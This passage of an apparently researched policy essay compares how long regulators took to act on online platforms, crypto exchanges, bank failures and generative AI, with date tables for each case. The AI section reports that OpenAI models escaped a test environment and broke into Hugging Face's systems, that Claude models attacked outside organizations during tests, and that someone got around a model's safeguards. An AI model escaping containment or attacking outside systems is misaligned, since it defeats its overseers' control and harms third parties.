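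The two largest fines were over illegal goods, so they are weak evidence that the Commission can control how social networks rank posts. But *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Temu must examine whether its recommendation algorithms help spread illegal products.

Several companies have sued to escape the stricter rules. Peers reports that the EU's General Court ruled against the fashion retailer Zalando in September 2025 and also against Amazon. Both companies have appealed. Amazon had won a temporary delay in publishing data about its advertisers, but a higher court overturned it. Challenges by three pornography companies were still pending in October 2026.

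Ofcom's fines have been much smaller. The first, in October 2025, was £20,000 against the message board 4chan for failing to answer a request for information. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter to a parliamentary committee, reports that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers by October 2026, for a total of more than £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and their combined £135,000 was less than 2 percent of the total.

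Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, says that most of these providers are small and based abroad, and that some have arranged their affairs to avoid enforcement. Ofcom can ask a court to cut off a site's income or block it in Britain, but not just because the site hasn't paid a fine. Larger firms have more to lose, since they usually have British assets and the Act allows fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue.

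Firms may still respond to the regulator when fines go unpaid. In September 2026 a pornography site introduced age checks as Ofcom fined its owner £730,000 (Ofcom, 2026). X also began sending Ofcom quarterly reports on how it handles complaints about hate and terror content (Ofcom, 2026). The rules are still expanding. Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) announced stricter measures in November.

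### The four dates

The alleged libel on CompuServe dates from 1990, which is a reasonable capability date for hosting in the United States. About 1995 is a better date for Europe, because commercial services reached many Europeans a few years later. The best single year for ranking is 2009, although platforms had experimented with it earlier.

The DSA has no clear trigger. In Britain, in January 2019, the father of Molly Russell, who had died at 14, publicly blamed Instagram for her death. This increased the pressure for a law, but the government had already promised one in 2018, so his statement is a weak trigger.

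The EU's effective date is August 2024, when the Commission legally bound TikTok to its promise to withdraw a rewards scheme from the EU. The scheme, part of an app TikTok had launched, gave users points for watching videos. For Britain, July 2025 is the best choice, because the largest pornography sites introduced age checks when the duty to have them took effect.

| Date or interval | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
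|---|---|---|---|
| Capability date, hosting | about 1995 | about 1995 | 1990 |
| Capability date, ranking | 2009 | 2009 | 2009 |
| Trigger date | none | January 2019, Molly Russell's case | none |
| Founding date | November 2022, DSA | October 2023, Online Safety Act | none yet |
| Effective date | August 2024, TikTok's withdrawal | July 2025, age checks | none yet |
| Hosting to founding | 27 years | 28 years | at least 36 years |
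| Ranking to founding | 13 years | 14 years | at least 17 years |
| Trigger to founding | none | 57 months | none |
| Founding to effective | 21 months | 21 months | none yet |
| Hosting to effective | 29 years | 30 years | at least 36 years |
| Ranking to effective | 15 years | 16 years | at least 17 years |

Under a looser standard, the EU's effective date would be April 2023, when the Commission first named the platforms subject to the strictest rules. For Germany alone, the founding date is 2017, about 22 years after hosting began there.

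The American entries have no end date yet because Congress has passed only narrow laws, such as a 2025 act requiring platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent. According to Techdirt, the House was preparing in June 2026 to vote on the KIDS Act, a broader package on children's safety. In late August, campaigners were still calling on Congress to act.

### American courts turn to design

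Without a federal statute, American lawyers have tried to get around Section 230 by suing over how platforms work instead of what users post. A 20-year-old woman told a Los Angeles jury that she had become addicted to social media as a child, and her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay. In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. Both companies have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

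The states have won far larger sums. In New Mexico a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for hiding the harm its apps did to young people's mental health, and in August a judge added $567 million, as Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* reports. But the judge would not order changes to Meta's algorithms, partly because of Section 230, according to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026). The Associated Press's *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) reports that in October a judge ordered Meta to pay the state another $25 billion for deceiving Facebook users about privacy and content moderation.

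The closest thing to American platform regulation is a settlement in which Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay 48 states up to $18 billion over ten years, according to The Free Speech Center's *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (2026). Meta also agreed to two-hour daily limits for young users that only a parent can lift, no push notifications during school hours, and an independent auditor. The deal needed court approval. The money comes to less than 1 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue per year, so the design changes may matter more. But they bind only Meta, and 30 percent of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar measures and paying as much.

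Courts have also narrowed Section 230. On 10 August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that it is a defense against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Meta and TikTok therefore could not immediately appeal a judge's refusal to dismiss the cases against them, and more than 3,000 lawsuits could go ahead. Masnick objects that early dismissal was the main point of the law, because the cost of winning a case can ruin a small website. An earlier judge on the same court had raised the same concern.

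One exception to this trend came in November, when New York's highest court voted 4–3 to dismiss lawsuits against social media companies over the racist murder of ten people in Buffalo in 2022 (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*). It ruled for Meta, Google and Reddit because it found that the killer's own planning and violence broke the causal link between the platforms' design and the deaths. The majority limited this reasoning to cases where a platform's design allegedly harmed someone other than the person suing (Goldman, 2026, *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*). An ordinary addiction case could therefore still succeed in New York.

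Platforms also use free speech as a defense. California bars them from using algorithmic feeds for children without a parent's consent. A federal judge has repeatedly refused to block the law, reasoning that predicting what a user will find interesting is not protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. Meta asked the Supreme Court in August to review a Nevada ruling on similar questions, according to MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026).

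### Growth and harm under forbearance

Section 230 plausibly helped American platforms grow. A new site could publish millions of posts without hiring lawyers to check them, and could remove abuse without becoming liable for what it missed. Techdirt's *intermediary liability* quotes an Economist article that attributes Europe's dependence on American technology to decades of overregulation.

The comparison with Europe is weaker evidence than it looks. European hosts also had immunity from 2000, though it was weaker, and the tougher laws began only in 2017. American firms already dominated the market by then, so those laws cannot explain why Europe had produced so few large platforms. The Economist's complaint is about business regulation in general, and Europe's many languages and smaller pool of investment probably mattered too.

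Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue the opposite in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. They compare the lack of technology laws to shortcuts in software, which save time at first but make every later change harder. In their view, Congress left the platforms' markets alone for so long that a few companies gained great power and surveillance became widespread. AI companies now build on those markets, so a law aimed only at AI would miss much of the problem.

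Section 230 is only partly to blame for this. It limits lawsuits over users' posts, but it never stopped Congress from passing a privacy law or requiring independent audits, as the EU did. The immunity probably brought benefits in the 1990s, when moderation was the pressing problem. It is much harder to argue that having no regulator brought similar benefits after 2009, when platforms were choosing what billions of people saw.

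## Rules written for the previous crisis: crypto exchanges and bank failures

Critics often complain that new financial rules are designed for the previous crisis, because legislators know what failed then but not what will fail next. Romano's *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014) argues that such rules aim at "yesterday's perceived problem, rather than tomorrow's." Dibadj's *Dodd-Frank* (2013) makes a similar criticism of the 2010 American financial law, but concedes that this is hard to avoid when regulators act after the event.

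The complaint that rules are written for the previous crisis holds only if new rules deal mainly with the failure that prompted them and the next failure has a different cause. If the same kind of failure keeps coming back, rules written for the last one are what the public needs. If both conditions are met, a measure of how long regulators took to catch up can be misleading, since a regulator may have working powers but none over the next danger.

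### How an exchange can lose its customers' money

On most stock markets, separate firms take a customer's order, match it with another order and hold the shares. A crypto exchange often does all three. It keeps customers' coins in a common pool, and the balance on a customer's screen is only an entry in the exchange's records.

Suppose 1,000 customers deposit one bitcoin each, and the exchange secretly lends 600 of the coins to a trading firm with the same owner. Each customer's account still shows one bitcoin. Nobody notices on a typical day, when 20 customers withdraw their coins and others make deposits. But if more than 400 want their coins at once, the exchange runs out, and the rest can only file a claim in bankruptcy. Collateral may not help, because if the trading firm has pledged a token that the exchange created, the token will lose its value just when the exchange needs to sell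 it.

Theft can also empty the pool. Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that began trading bitcoin in 2010, handled about 70 percent of the world's bitcoin trades at its peak. It failed in February 2014, reporting that about 850,000 bitcoins, then worth nearly half a billion dollars, were missing. It later found 200,000 of them. Thieves had been taking coins since 2011, while customers kept trading balances that the exchange no longer had enough coins to cover.

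Japan responded in May 2016 with a law that made exchanges register and keep customers' assets apart from their own. New York State's financial regulator had started earlier, opening an inquiry into virtual currency in August 2013, before Mt. Gox failed. In June 2015 it introduced a license that barred firms from lending or using the coins they held for customers. Several exchanges stopped serving New Yorkers rather than apply for the license.

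### A European law prompted by Libra

The EU settled the text of its Markets in Crypto-Assets regulation (MiCA) before FTX, a large exchange, went bankrupt in November 2022. It adopted the law the following spring, and people often describe MiCA as a response to FTX. Ministers encouraged this account. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital finance* reports that a minister said at the time that recent events had confirmed the need for the rules.

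A better candidate for the trigger is Libra, a digital currency that Facebook announced in June 2019. It was to be a stablecoin, a token that holds a steady value because its issuer backs it with assets. Facebook had more than two billion users, so European governments feared that a private company could run a currency that rivaled their own. In September 2019, France's finance minister said he could not allow Libra on European soil. The European Commission had been studying crypto rules since 2018, but Libra made that work urgent. Facebook's partners abandoned the project in January 2022 without issuing any coins.

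| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2019 | Facebook announces Libra |
| September 2020 | Commission proposes MiCA |
| November 2021 | National governments agree their negotiating position |
| May 2022 | TerraUSD, a large stablecoin, collapses |
| June 2022 | Parliament and governments reach provisional agreement |
| October 2022 | Negotiators endorse the final wording |
| November 2022 | FTX fails |
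| April–May 2023 | Parliament and governments adopt MiCA |
| June 2024 | Stablecoin rules apply |
| December 2024 | Rules for exchanges apply |
| July 2026 | Last grace period for existing firms ends |

CDE Almería's *Council adopts EU rules on crypto assets market* dates the proposal to 24 September 2020, more than two years before FTX went bankrupt. The agreement of 30 June 2022 already covered trading venues and the wallets that hold customers' coins, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital finance* (2022). After that, the text mainly needed legal checks and translation. FTX's collapse may have widened the margin of the final vote, which the European Parliament's *Digital finance* (2023) records as 517 to 38, but it cannot explain what the law contains.

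### Which rules would have reached FTX

FTX was based in the Bahamas. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned most of a trading firm, Alameda Research, which borrowed FTX customers' deposits and pledged FTX's own token as collateral. A news report on Alameda's finances started a run on FTX in early November 2022. FTX stopped paying withdrawals within a week and turned out to be about $8 billion short. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

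Several of MiCA's rules forbid what FTX did (EUR-Lex, 2024). An exchange must prevent customers' coins from being used for its own account. It must also place customers' cash in a separate account at a bank or central bank by the end of the next business day after receiving it. FTX customers' dollars had gone into bank accounts that Alameda controlled. A firm that holds coins for customers must keep them apart from its own on the blockchain, the shared ledger that records who controls each coin, so that the firm's creditors cannot claim them in a bankruptcy.

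Other MiCA rules would have done less. The law bars an exchange from trading for itself on its own platform, but Alameda was legally a separate company. An exchange must also prevent or manage conflicts of interest with firms linked to it, but this leaves a lot to the supervisor's judgment. It must hold capital equal to a quarter of the previous year's fixed overheads or a fixed minimum, whichever is higher. An exchange with fixed overheads of €400 million would need €100 million in capital, even if it held €10 billion for customers. Managers must be of good repute, but Bankman-Fried would probably have passed that test in 2021.

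FTX's foreign base would have been a further problem. A firm outside the EU needs no license to serve a European who approaches it entirely on their own initiative, but it loses this exemption if it solicited the customer by any means, including advertising. FTX advertised heavily and would have struggled to claim the exemption, but a European regulator would still have had to enforce the rule against a company in the Bahamas.

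A written ban also does little by itself, because FTX's own terms of service already promised not to lend customers' coins. MiCA adds supervision to the ban (Zetzsche, Sinnig and Nikolakopoulou, 2024). Two FTX subsidiaries offer some evidence that supervision helps. As FTX was failing, Japan's regulator ordered the local subsidiary to keep its assets in the country, and customers could withdraw their money from February 2023. In the United States, the futures regulator supervised LedgerX, a derivatives exchange that FTX had bought, and LedgerX stayed solvent. But both subsidiaries were small, so Bankman-Fried may have had little reason to take their assets.

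The complaint that rules are written for the previous crisis is only half right for crypto. Libra shaped MiCA's detailed stablecoin rules, which the EU applied before the rest of MiCA. But FTX failed in much the same way as Mt. Gox, with customers' coins missing from the pool, and the Japanese law that Mt. Gox had prompted protected FTX's customers in Japan.

### The four dates for crypto exchanges

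| Date or interval | European Union | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability date | 2010 | 2010 | 2010 |
| Trigger date | June 2019, Libra | February 2014, Mt. Gox | none |
| Founding date | June 2023, MiCA in force | May 2016, registration law | none yet |
| Effective date | December 2024, first licenses | September 2017, first registrations | none yet |
| Capability to founding | 13 years | 6 years | at least 16 years |
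| Trigger to founding | 48 months | 27 months | none |
| Founding to effective | 18 months | 16 months | none yet |
| Capability to effective | 14 years | 7 years | at least 16 years |

Counting FTX's collapse as the European trigger would cut the interval from trigger to founding from 48 months to seven, and the EU would look about as fast as Congress was after Nader's book.

A stricter effective date for the EU would be July 2026, when firms that had been operating under older national rules needed a license. Hodge (2026) reports poor compliance in *Thousands of crypto firms miss EU license deadline*. Some of those firms may have closed or left the EU, so missing the deadline does not always mean breaking the law.

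American exchanges are subject to state licensing and federal money-laundering rules but have no national regulator of their own. A 2025 federal law covers only stablecoin issuers. In July 2025 the House passed a broader bill, the Clarity Act, which would divide oversight between the SEC and the CFTC and require exchanges to register and keep customers' assets separate, according to Amendment's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*. The bill failed a procedural vote in the Senate on 15 September 2026. PYMNTS's *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?* (2026) describes the vote as a major setback for the industry, which had spent years asking for clear rules. The industry's support was not enough to get the bill through, as with radio before 1926, even after a major bankruptcy.

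### Accounting reform and the crisis of 2008

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships that did not appear on its balance sheet. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned large consulting fees from the company. After the telephone company WorldCom admitted to a bigger accounting fraud in June 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act within weeks. The Act created a board to oversee auditors, limited the other services they could sell to the companies they audited, and required executives to certify their companies' accounts.

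These rules addressed the last failure, but Congress did not invent all of them for that purpose. Romano points out that advocates had been promoting several of them for years. The requirement that auditors check a company's internal controls, one of the Act's most expensive provisions, came almost word for word from a 1991 banking law that Congress passed in response to the savings and loan crisis.

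The next crisis, in 2008, came mainly from mortgage securities. Romano cites studies finding that the governance changes did not help financial firms survive it. That is a harsh test for an accounting law that wasn't meant to stop banks from making bad loans. But accounting did play some part in the crisis. Lehman Brothers used a device called Repo 105 to move about $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of a quarter, much as Enron had hidden debt, and the new certifications did not prevent it.

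Romano more directly blames the Basel accords, the international rules on bank capital. They required banks to hold less capital against mortgages than against most other loans, so banks around the world bought similar assets and lost money on them together. If this is right, existing rules can influence where the next crisis starts, because firms put their money where the rules are lightest.

### Bank rules and the failures of 2023

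After 2008, regulators made banks hold more capital against loans that might not be repaid and more assets they could sell quickly. They also introduced stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a hypothetical recession. Regulators treated government bonds as the safest assets because governments like that of the United States rarely default.

But a safe bond can still lose value. A $100 bond that pays $1.50 a year for ten years is worth about $80 once new bonds pay 4 percent. Silicon Valley Bank had bought many such bonds, mostly government-backed mortgage securities, while interest rates were low. Rates rose sharply in 2022. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bonds it had sold, and the next day customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits. Regulators closed it on 10 March. Signature Bank failed two days later and First Republic in May.

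The bank failures only partly fit the complaint that rules are written for the previous crisis. The rules concentrated on bad loans, while the failures came from bonds that were unlikely to default but lost value when interest rates rose. Even the Federal Reserve's 2022 stress test assumed that rates would fall in a severe recession. But regulators already understood the danger of rising rates, which had ruined many savings and loan associations around 1980. Supervisors had repeatedly warned Silicon Valley Bank about its risk management without forcing it to change.

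Congress had also weakened the rules. A law of May 2018 freed most banks with less than $250 billion in assets from the strictest requirements, and the Federal Reserve loosened them further in 2019. Silicon Valley Bank had $209 billion in assets. Five years before the bank failed, Coffee (2018) suggested that stress testing might have been the most useful part of the 2010 law, and that its rollback had been predictable. The Federal Reserve's own review in 2023 estimated that under the earlier rules the bank would have been about 9 percent short of the liquid assets it needed at the end of 2022. The bank would have had to act sooner, though no liquidity rule required banks to prepare for losing a quarter of their deposits in a day.

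The 2023 failures are therefore weaker evidence for the complaint than they seem. The post-2008 rules gave too little weight to interest rates, but lax supervision and the rollback probably mattered at least as much.

The crypto and banking cases also overlap. Silvergate, a California bank that had bought the remains of Libra, lost most of its crypto customers' deposits after FTX failed, and announced its closure two days before regulators shut Silicon Valley Bank. The issuer of USDC, a leading stablecoin, had $3.3 billion at Silicon Valley Bank, and the token briefly fell below 90 cents. MiCA requires issuers of stablecoins tied to a single currency to keep at least 30 percent of their reserves in bank deposits. Its drafters wanted issuers to have quick access to their reserves, and agreed on the rule before the 2023 failures showed that large deposits could be a risk.

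### Whether crisis laws should expire

Romano's remedy for badly aimed laws is a sunset clause, under which a law lapses after a fixed period, perhaps five or six years, unless Congress votes to renew it. By then people should know more about what caused the crisis and what the law has done. The law would include criteria for judging its effects, such as whether banks had become sounder and whether small businesses paid more for credit. A panel of independent experts would recommend renewal, revision or repeal. If congressional committees did nothing, the recommendation would automatically go to a vote.

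Romano argues that without a deadline Congress rarely returns to a flawed law. Congress took eight years to exempt the smallest companies from Sarbanes-Oxley's audit of internal controls. In her later work on the "iron law," she adds that large firms lose interest in repeal once they have paid to comply, because the cost keeps competitors out. She quotes the head of Goldman Sachs comparing regulation to a moat around the bank's business.

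Sunset clauses have had mixed results in the United States. Romano reports that 35 states passed sunset laws in the late 1970s, and that the reviews improved some agencies and closed others, though no major ones. Congress gave the CFTC an expiry date when it created the agency in 1974. But when its authorization ran out in 2013, Congress kept funding it, so a deadline does not guarantee a serious review.

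Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, sees the opposite danger, that reforms will be weakened once the crisis has passed. Investors are numerous and badly organized, while the financial industry is rich and well organized. In his account, politicians have a reason to organize investors only during a crisis, and reform passes in that short period. Agencies then apply the law half-heartedly, enforcement weakens and legislators cut the law back. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve." Rules that protect the financial system as a whole are especially vulnerable, because even groups that usually speak for investors may worry that such rules will reduce lending and employment. Coffee thinks that the flaws in crisis laws usually disappear quickly anyway, and that industry would control any review held when a law was due to expire.

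Romano replies that labor unions, public pension funds and trial lawyers lobby all the time, not just in a crisis, and that businesses often disagree with one another. She also says Coffee is inconsistent to claim that industry dominates the agencies after a crisis while trusting those agencies to repair bad rules. But an industry that weakens every costly rule would weaken some bad ones too, so Coffee's two claims can both be true.

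The 2018 rollback fits Coffee's cycle better than Romano's view that financial rules only accumulate, but most of the 2010 law survived, including its requirements for swaps.

The strongest argument against sunset clauses is that a deadlocked Congress would let a law lapse that would otherwise stay in place. Delay worked against the railroads under the Hepburn Act of 1906, but under a sunset clause it would work against whoever wants to keep a rule. With a six-year clause, the 2010 law would have been due to expire in 2016, when Republicans, nearly all of whom had opposed it when it passed, controlled both houses. Romano's automatic vote would have guaranteed a decision but not a majority for renewal, so the whole law could have lapsed even if the experts had recommended keeping it.

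By June 2027, the Commission must report on how MiCA is working, and it can propose changes. The law has no practical expiry date: EU Monitor's *Regulation 2023/1114* (2023) lists the end of its validity as 31 December 9999. The review produces much of the information Romano wants, and the law stays in force if legislators cannot agree, but they do not have to act on the report.

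## Laws made before a disaster: generative AI

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Twenty months later the European Union had a statute covering the models behind such chatbots, without having waited for a crash or a mass accident. But by early December 2026 it had not used the statute to fine a developer of those models or order one to change a product.

Anticipatory legislation sets rules for a harm that has mostly not happened yet. It produces an early founding date almost by definition, but it brings oversight sooner only if the overseer also gets its powers early.

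### When the clock starts

November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, is a reasonable capability date because ChatGPT reached about 100 million people within roughly two months. OpenAI had sold access to an earlier model, GPT-3, since 2020, and counting from then would add more than two years to every lag below. But the public used GPT-3 mostly through other companies' apps, often without knowing it, so 2020 is better treated as the earliest defensible date.

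### Italy and China in 2023

Four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy became the first country to stop it, using a privacy law already in force, the EU's GDPR. On 20 March 2023 a data breach let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to PPC Land. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI complied by blocking Italian users, then restored the service at the end of April after adding privacy notices and an age check.

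The authority later fined OpenAI €15 million, in November 2024, but a Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the judges decided the case on jurisdiction and never examined whether OpenAI had broken the privacy law. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European base normally takes the lead. OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time of the breach but set one up in Ireland before the fine.

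China quickly wrote new rules for generative AI. Its internet regulator and six other government bodies issued interim measures in July 2023, and these took effect on 15 August. Companies offering chatbots to the public were responsible for what the chatbots wrote, which had to reflect "core socialist values." If a service could influence public opinion, the company also had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithms. At the end of August, Baidu and several other firms opened their chatbots to everyone after getting official approval.

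China's rule on synthetic media, dated 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release, already covered computer-generated text, so one could argue that China's lag was negative. Baidu had offered its chatbot only to a limited group since March 2023, so part of the delay was companies waiting for the state. The measures also protected the government from its critics, as well as the public from the companies. A state that already censors the internet can extend its controls to chatbots with little new machinery.

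### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. The proposal sorted AI systems by use, banning a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behavior, and putting duties on "high-risk" ones, such as ranking job applicants. This scheme did not fit well with a model that could rank applicants, write poems or help with a fraud, depending on what the user typed. After ChatGPT came out, the Parliament and the national governments added separate duties for general-purpose models. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

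The duties apply in stages, as set out in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and by law firms:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties |
| August 2027 | Enforcement extends to models released before August 2025 |
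| December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, postponed from August 2026 |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems built into products, postponed from August 2027 |

Developers of the most advanced models must notify the European Commission of them, then assess and reduce the models' risks to society as a whole. For the first year, the Commission could not punish developers who failed to comply. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, test a model, fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or have the model withdrawn. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission, 2026) calls talks with developers the Commission's "first tool of choice" and reserves these powers for cases where talks are not enough.

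The high-risk duties, the core of the original proposal, do not yet apply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law postponed them because many of the technical standards and guidelines firms would need were unfinished. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have applied.

Enforcement also requires enough staff. The Commission's AI Office has sole authority over general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. National authorities are supposed to supervise most other AI systems, but in July the law blog Data Protection Report (2026) expected most member states to miss the August deadline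 for setting up those authorities.

Legislators moved much faster on one part of the Act. In January 2026 there was an outcry over sexualized images of real women and children that people had made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The Commission had proposed a law amending the Act two months earlier for other reasons, and legislators added to it a ban on AI systems that make such images. The ban began to apply on 2 December, within a year of the scandal, while the same law postponed the duties written in advance.

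### The first test of the EU's powers

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had attacked outside organizations during tests. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations. Two days later it had not opened them, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent the requests and was assessing the replies. Proceedings could begin in December or slip to January.

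The Act may not cover what happened, a doubt that Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had already raised in October. The Act exempts research, and both companies were testing their models when the break-ins occurred. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act covers this. Its drafters were mostly thinking of models already on sale, whereas the first serious incidents came from models under test.

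### Presidents and state legislatures

The United States began with an executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The order does not count as a founding date because it was neither a statute nor an agency. If it did count, the American founding date would fall 11 months after ChatGPT's release, and a second lag would start at the revocation.

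State legislatures went further. California's governor vetoed a strict bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. No AI model had caused such an incident by then. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

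New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to file the same kind of report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which also takes effect in January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, though the audits don't start until 2028.

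In December 2025 the White House issued an executive order that aimed to override or penalize state AI laws it considered burdensome, complaining of a "patchwork" of different rules. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) thought the states were certain to challenge any concrete step. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and all three laws were still on the books a year later.

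### Export controls as AI regulation

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The federal government responded within two months. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order of 2 June, told officials to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models it covered. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing.

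Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. In practice the company had to switch the models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details about the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards. It complied the same day but disputed the danger, arguing that other companies' models could find the same minor software flaws.

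The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The restrictions lasted 18 days. The Commerce Secretary lifted them in a letter of 30 June, quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026), and Anthropic had restored access by 1 July.

At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners, and it got clearance for a general release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, since every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank opposes the administration on most things, but it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects that no statute set the standard or gave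 the company a route to appeal. The framework was still unpublished in October, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

### The four dates by jurisdiction

The capability date is November 2022 in every row. State laws do not count as national founding dates, so California, New York and Illinois have their own rows.

| Jurisdiction | Trigger date | Founding date | Effective date | Capability to founding | Capability to effective |
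|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, under the GDPR | March 2023, data breach | none, older law | March 2023, ChatGPT blocked | none | 4 months |
| China | none | August 2023, interim measures | August 2023, first approvals | 8 months | 9 months |
| European Union | none | August 2024, AI Act | none yet | 20 months | at least 4 years |
| United States, federal | April 2026, Mythos | none yet | none yet | at least 4 years | at least 4 years |
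| California | none | September 2025, SB 53 | January 2026, safety plans due | 34 months | 37 months |
| New York | none | December 2025, RAISE Act | none yet | 36 months | at least 4 years |
| Illinois | none | July 2026, SB 315 | none yet | 43 months | at least 4 years |

The railroad commission could demand testimony from 1887, long before it could change a rate. By the same standard, the EU's effective date should not be set at late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic answered the Commission's requests for information. The date for California is generous, because obeying the law took little extra work. Anthropic published its plan before the duty began, but the leading developers had already been issuing similar documents voluntarily.

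The effective date in the federal row would be 12 June 2026 if an older law counted, because the Commerce Department gave an order that day and a company obeyed it within hours. The federal government had a working power over AI models without a founding statute, while the railroad commission of 1887 had a founding statute but no working power.

### Faster response or earlier founding date

The EU's 20-month lag was short largely by luck, because ChatGPT happened to appear when work on the AI Act was almost half done. The Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force, longer than the Digital Services Act (23 months) or the crypto law (33 months). If ChatGPT had come out on the day of the proposal, the same process would have produced a lag of more than three years.

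The postponements also suggest that a law is easier to delay when it precedes a disaster. Victims of a disaster object if officials put off enforcing the law that followed it, but people protected by a law made in advance don't know that they would have been the victims, while companies know what compliance will cost them. Sexualized images had identifiable victims, and the ban on them took effect on time. Unfinished standards are enough to explain the delay to the high-risk duties, so the politics may have mattered less than this suggests, although nobody seems to have faced serious consequences for leaving the standards unfinished.

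An early statute still saves time. When the agents escaped in the summer of 2026, the Commission had an office that had been questioning developers for a year, and its power to fine them began within weeks. Congress, by contrast, would have had to start by drafting a bill, and it was still discussing several when the year ended.

China's response was faster by any measure, and so was Italy's order, though it relied on a privacy law that happened to apply. For the EU and the American states, the evidence so far shows little more than an earlier founding date. That could change soon. If the Commission opened a case in January and the companies obeyed a binding decision during 2027, the EU's total wait would be about five years.

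### The case for restraint

Some scholars don't consider a short lag an achievement. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) describes a cycle, from the printing press through the elevator to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at an invention, come to fear it and then legislate. He prefers to leave most problems to general law. For example, a chatbot that accuses a real person of an invented crime raises a question of libel, and judges have decided libel cases for centuries.

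Dickinson gives several reasons to distrust special laws. Legislators cannot know how a technology will develop, so they settle questions before anyone understands them. Large companies have the most influence over the drafting and can best afford to comply. He cites the small network Bluesky, which stopped serving Mississippi after the state required social media sites to check users' ages. Agencies also find rules so laborious to revise that outdated ones stay in force. He would still allow new law, but wants it to be "rare, modest, and general."

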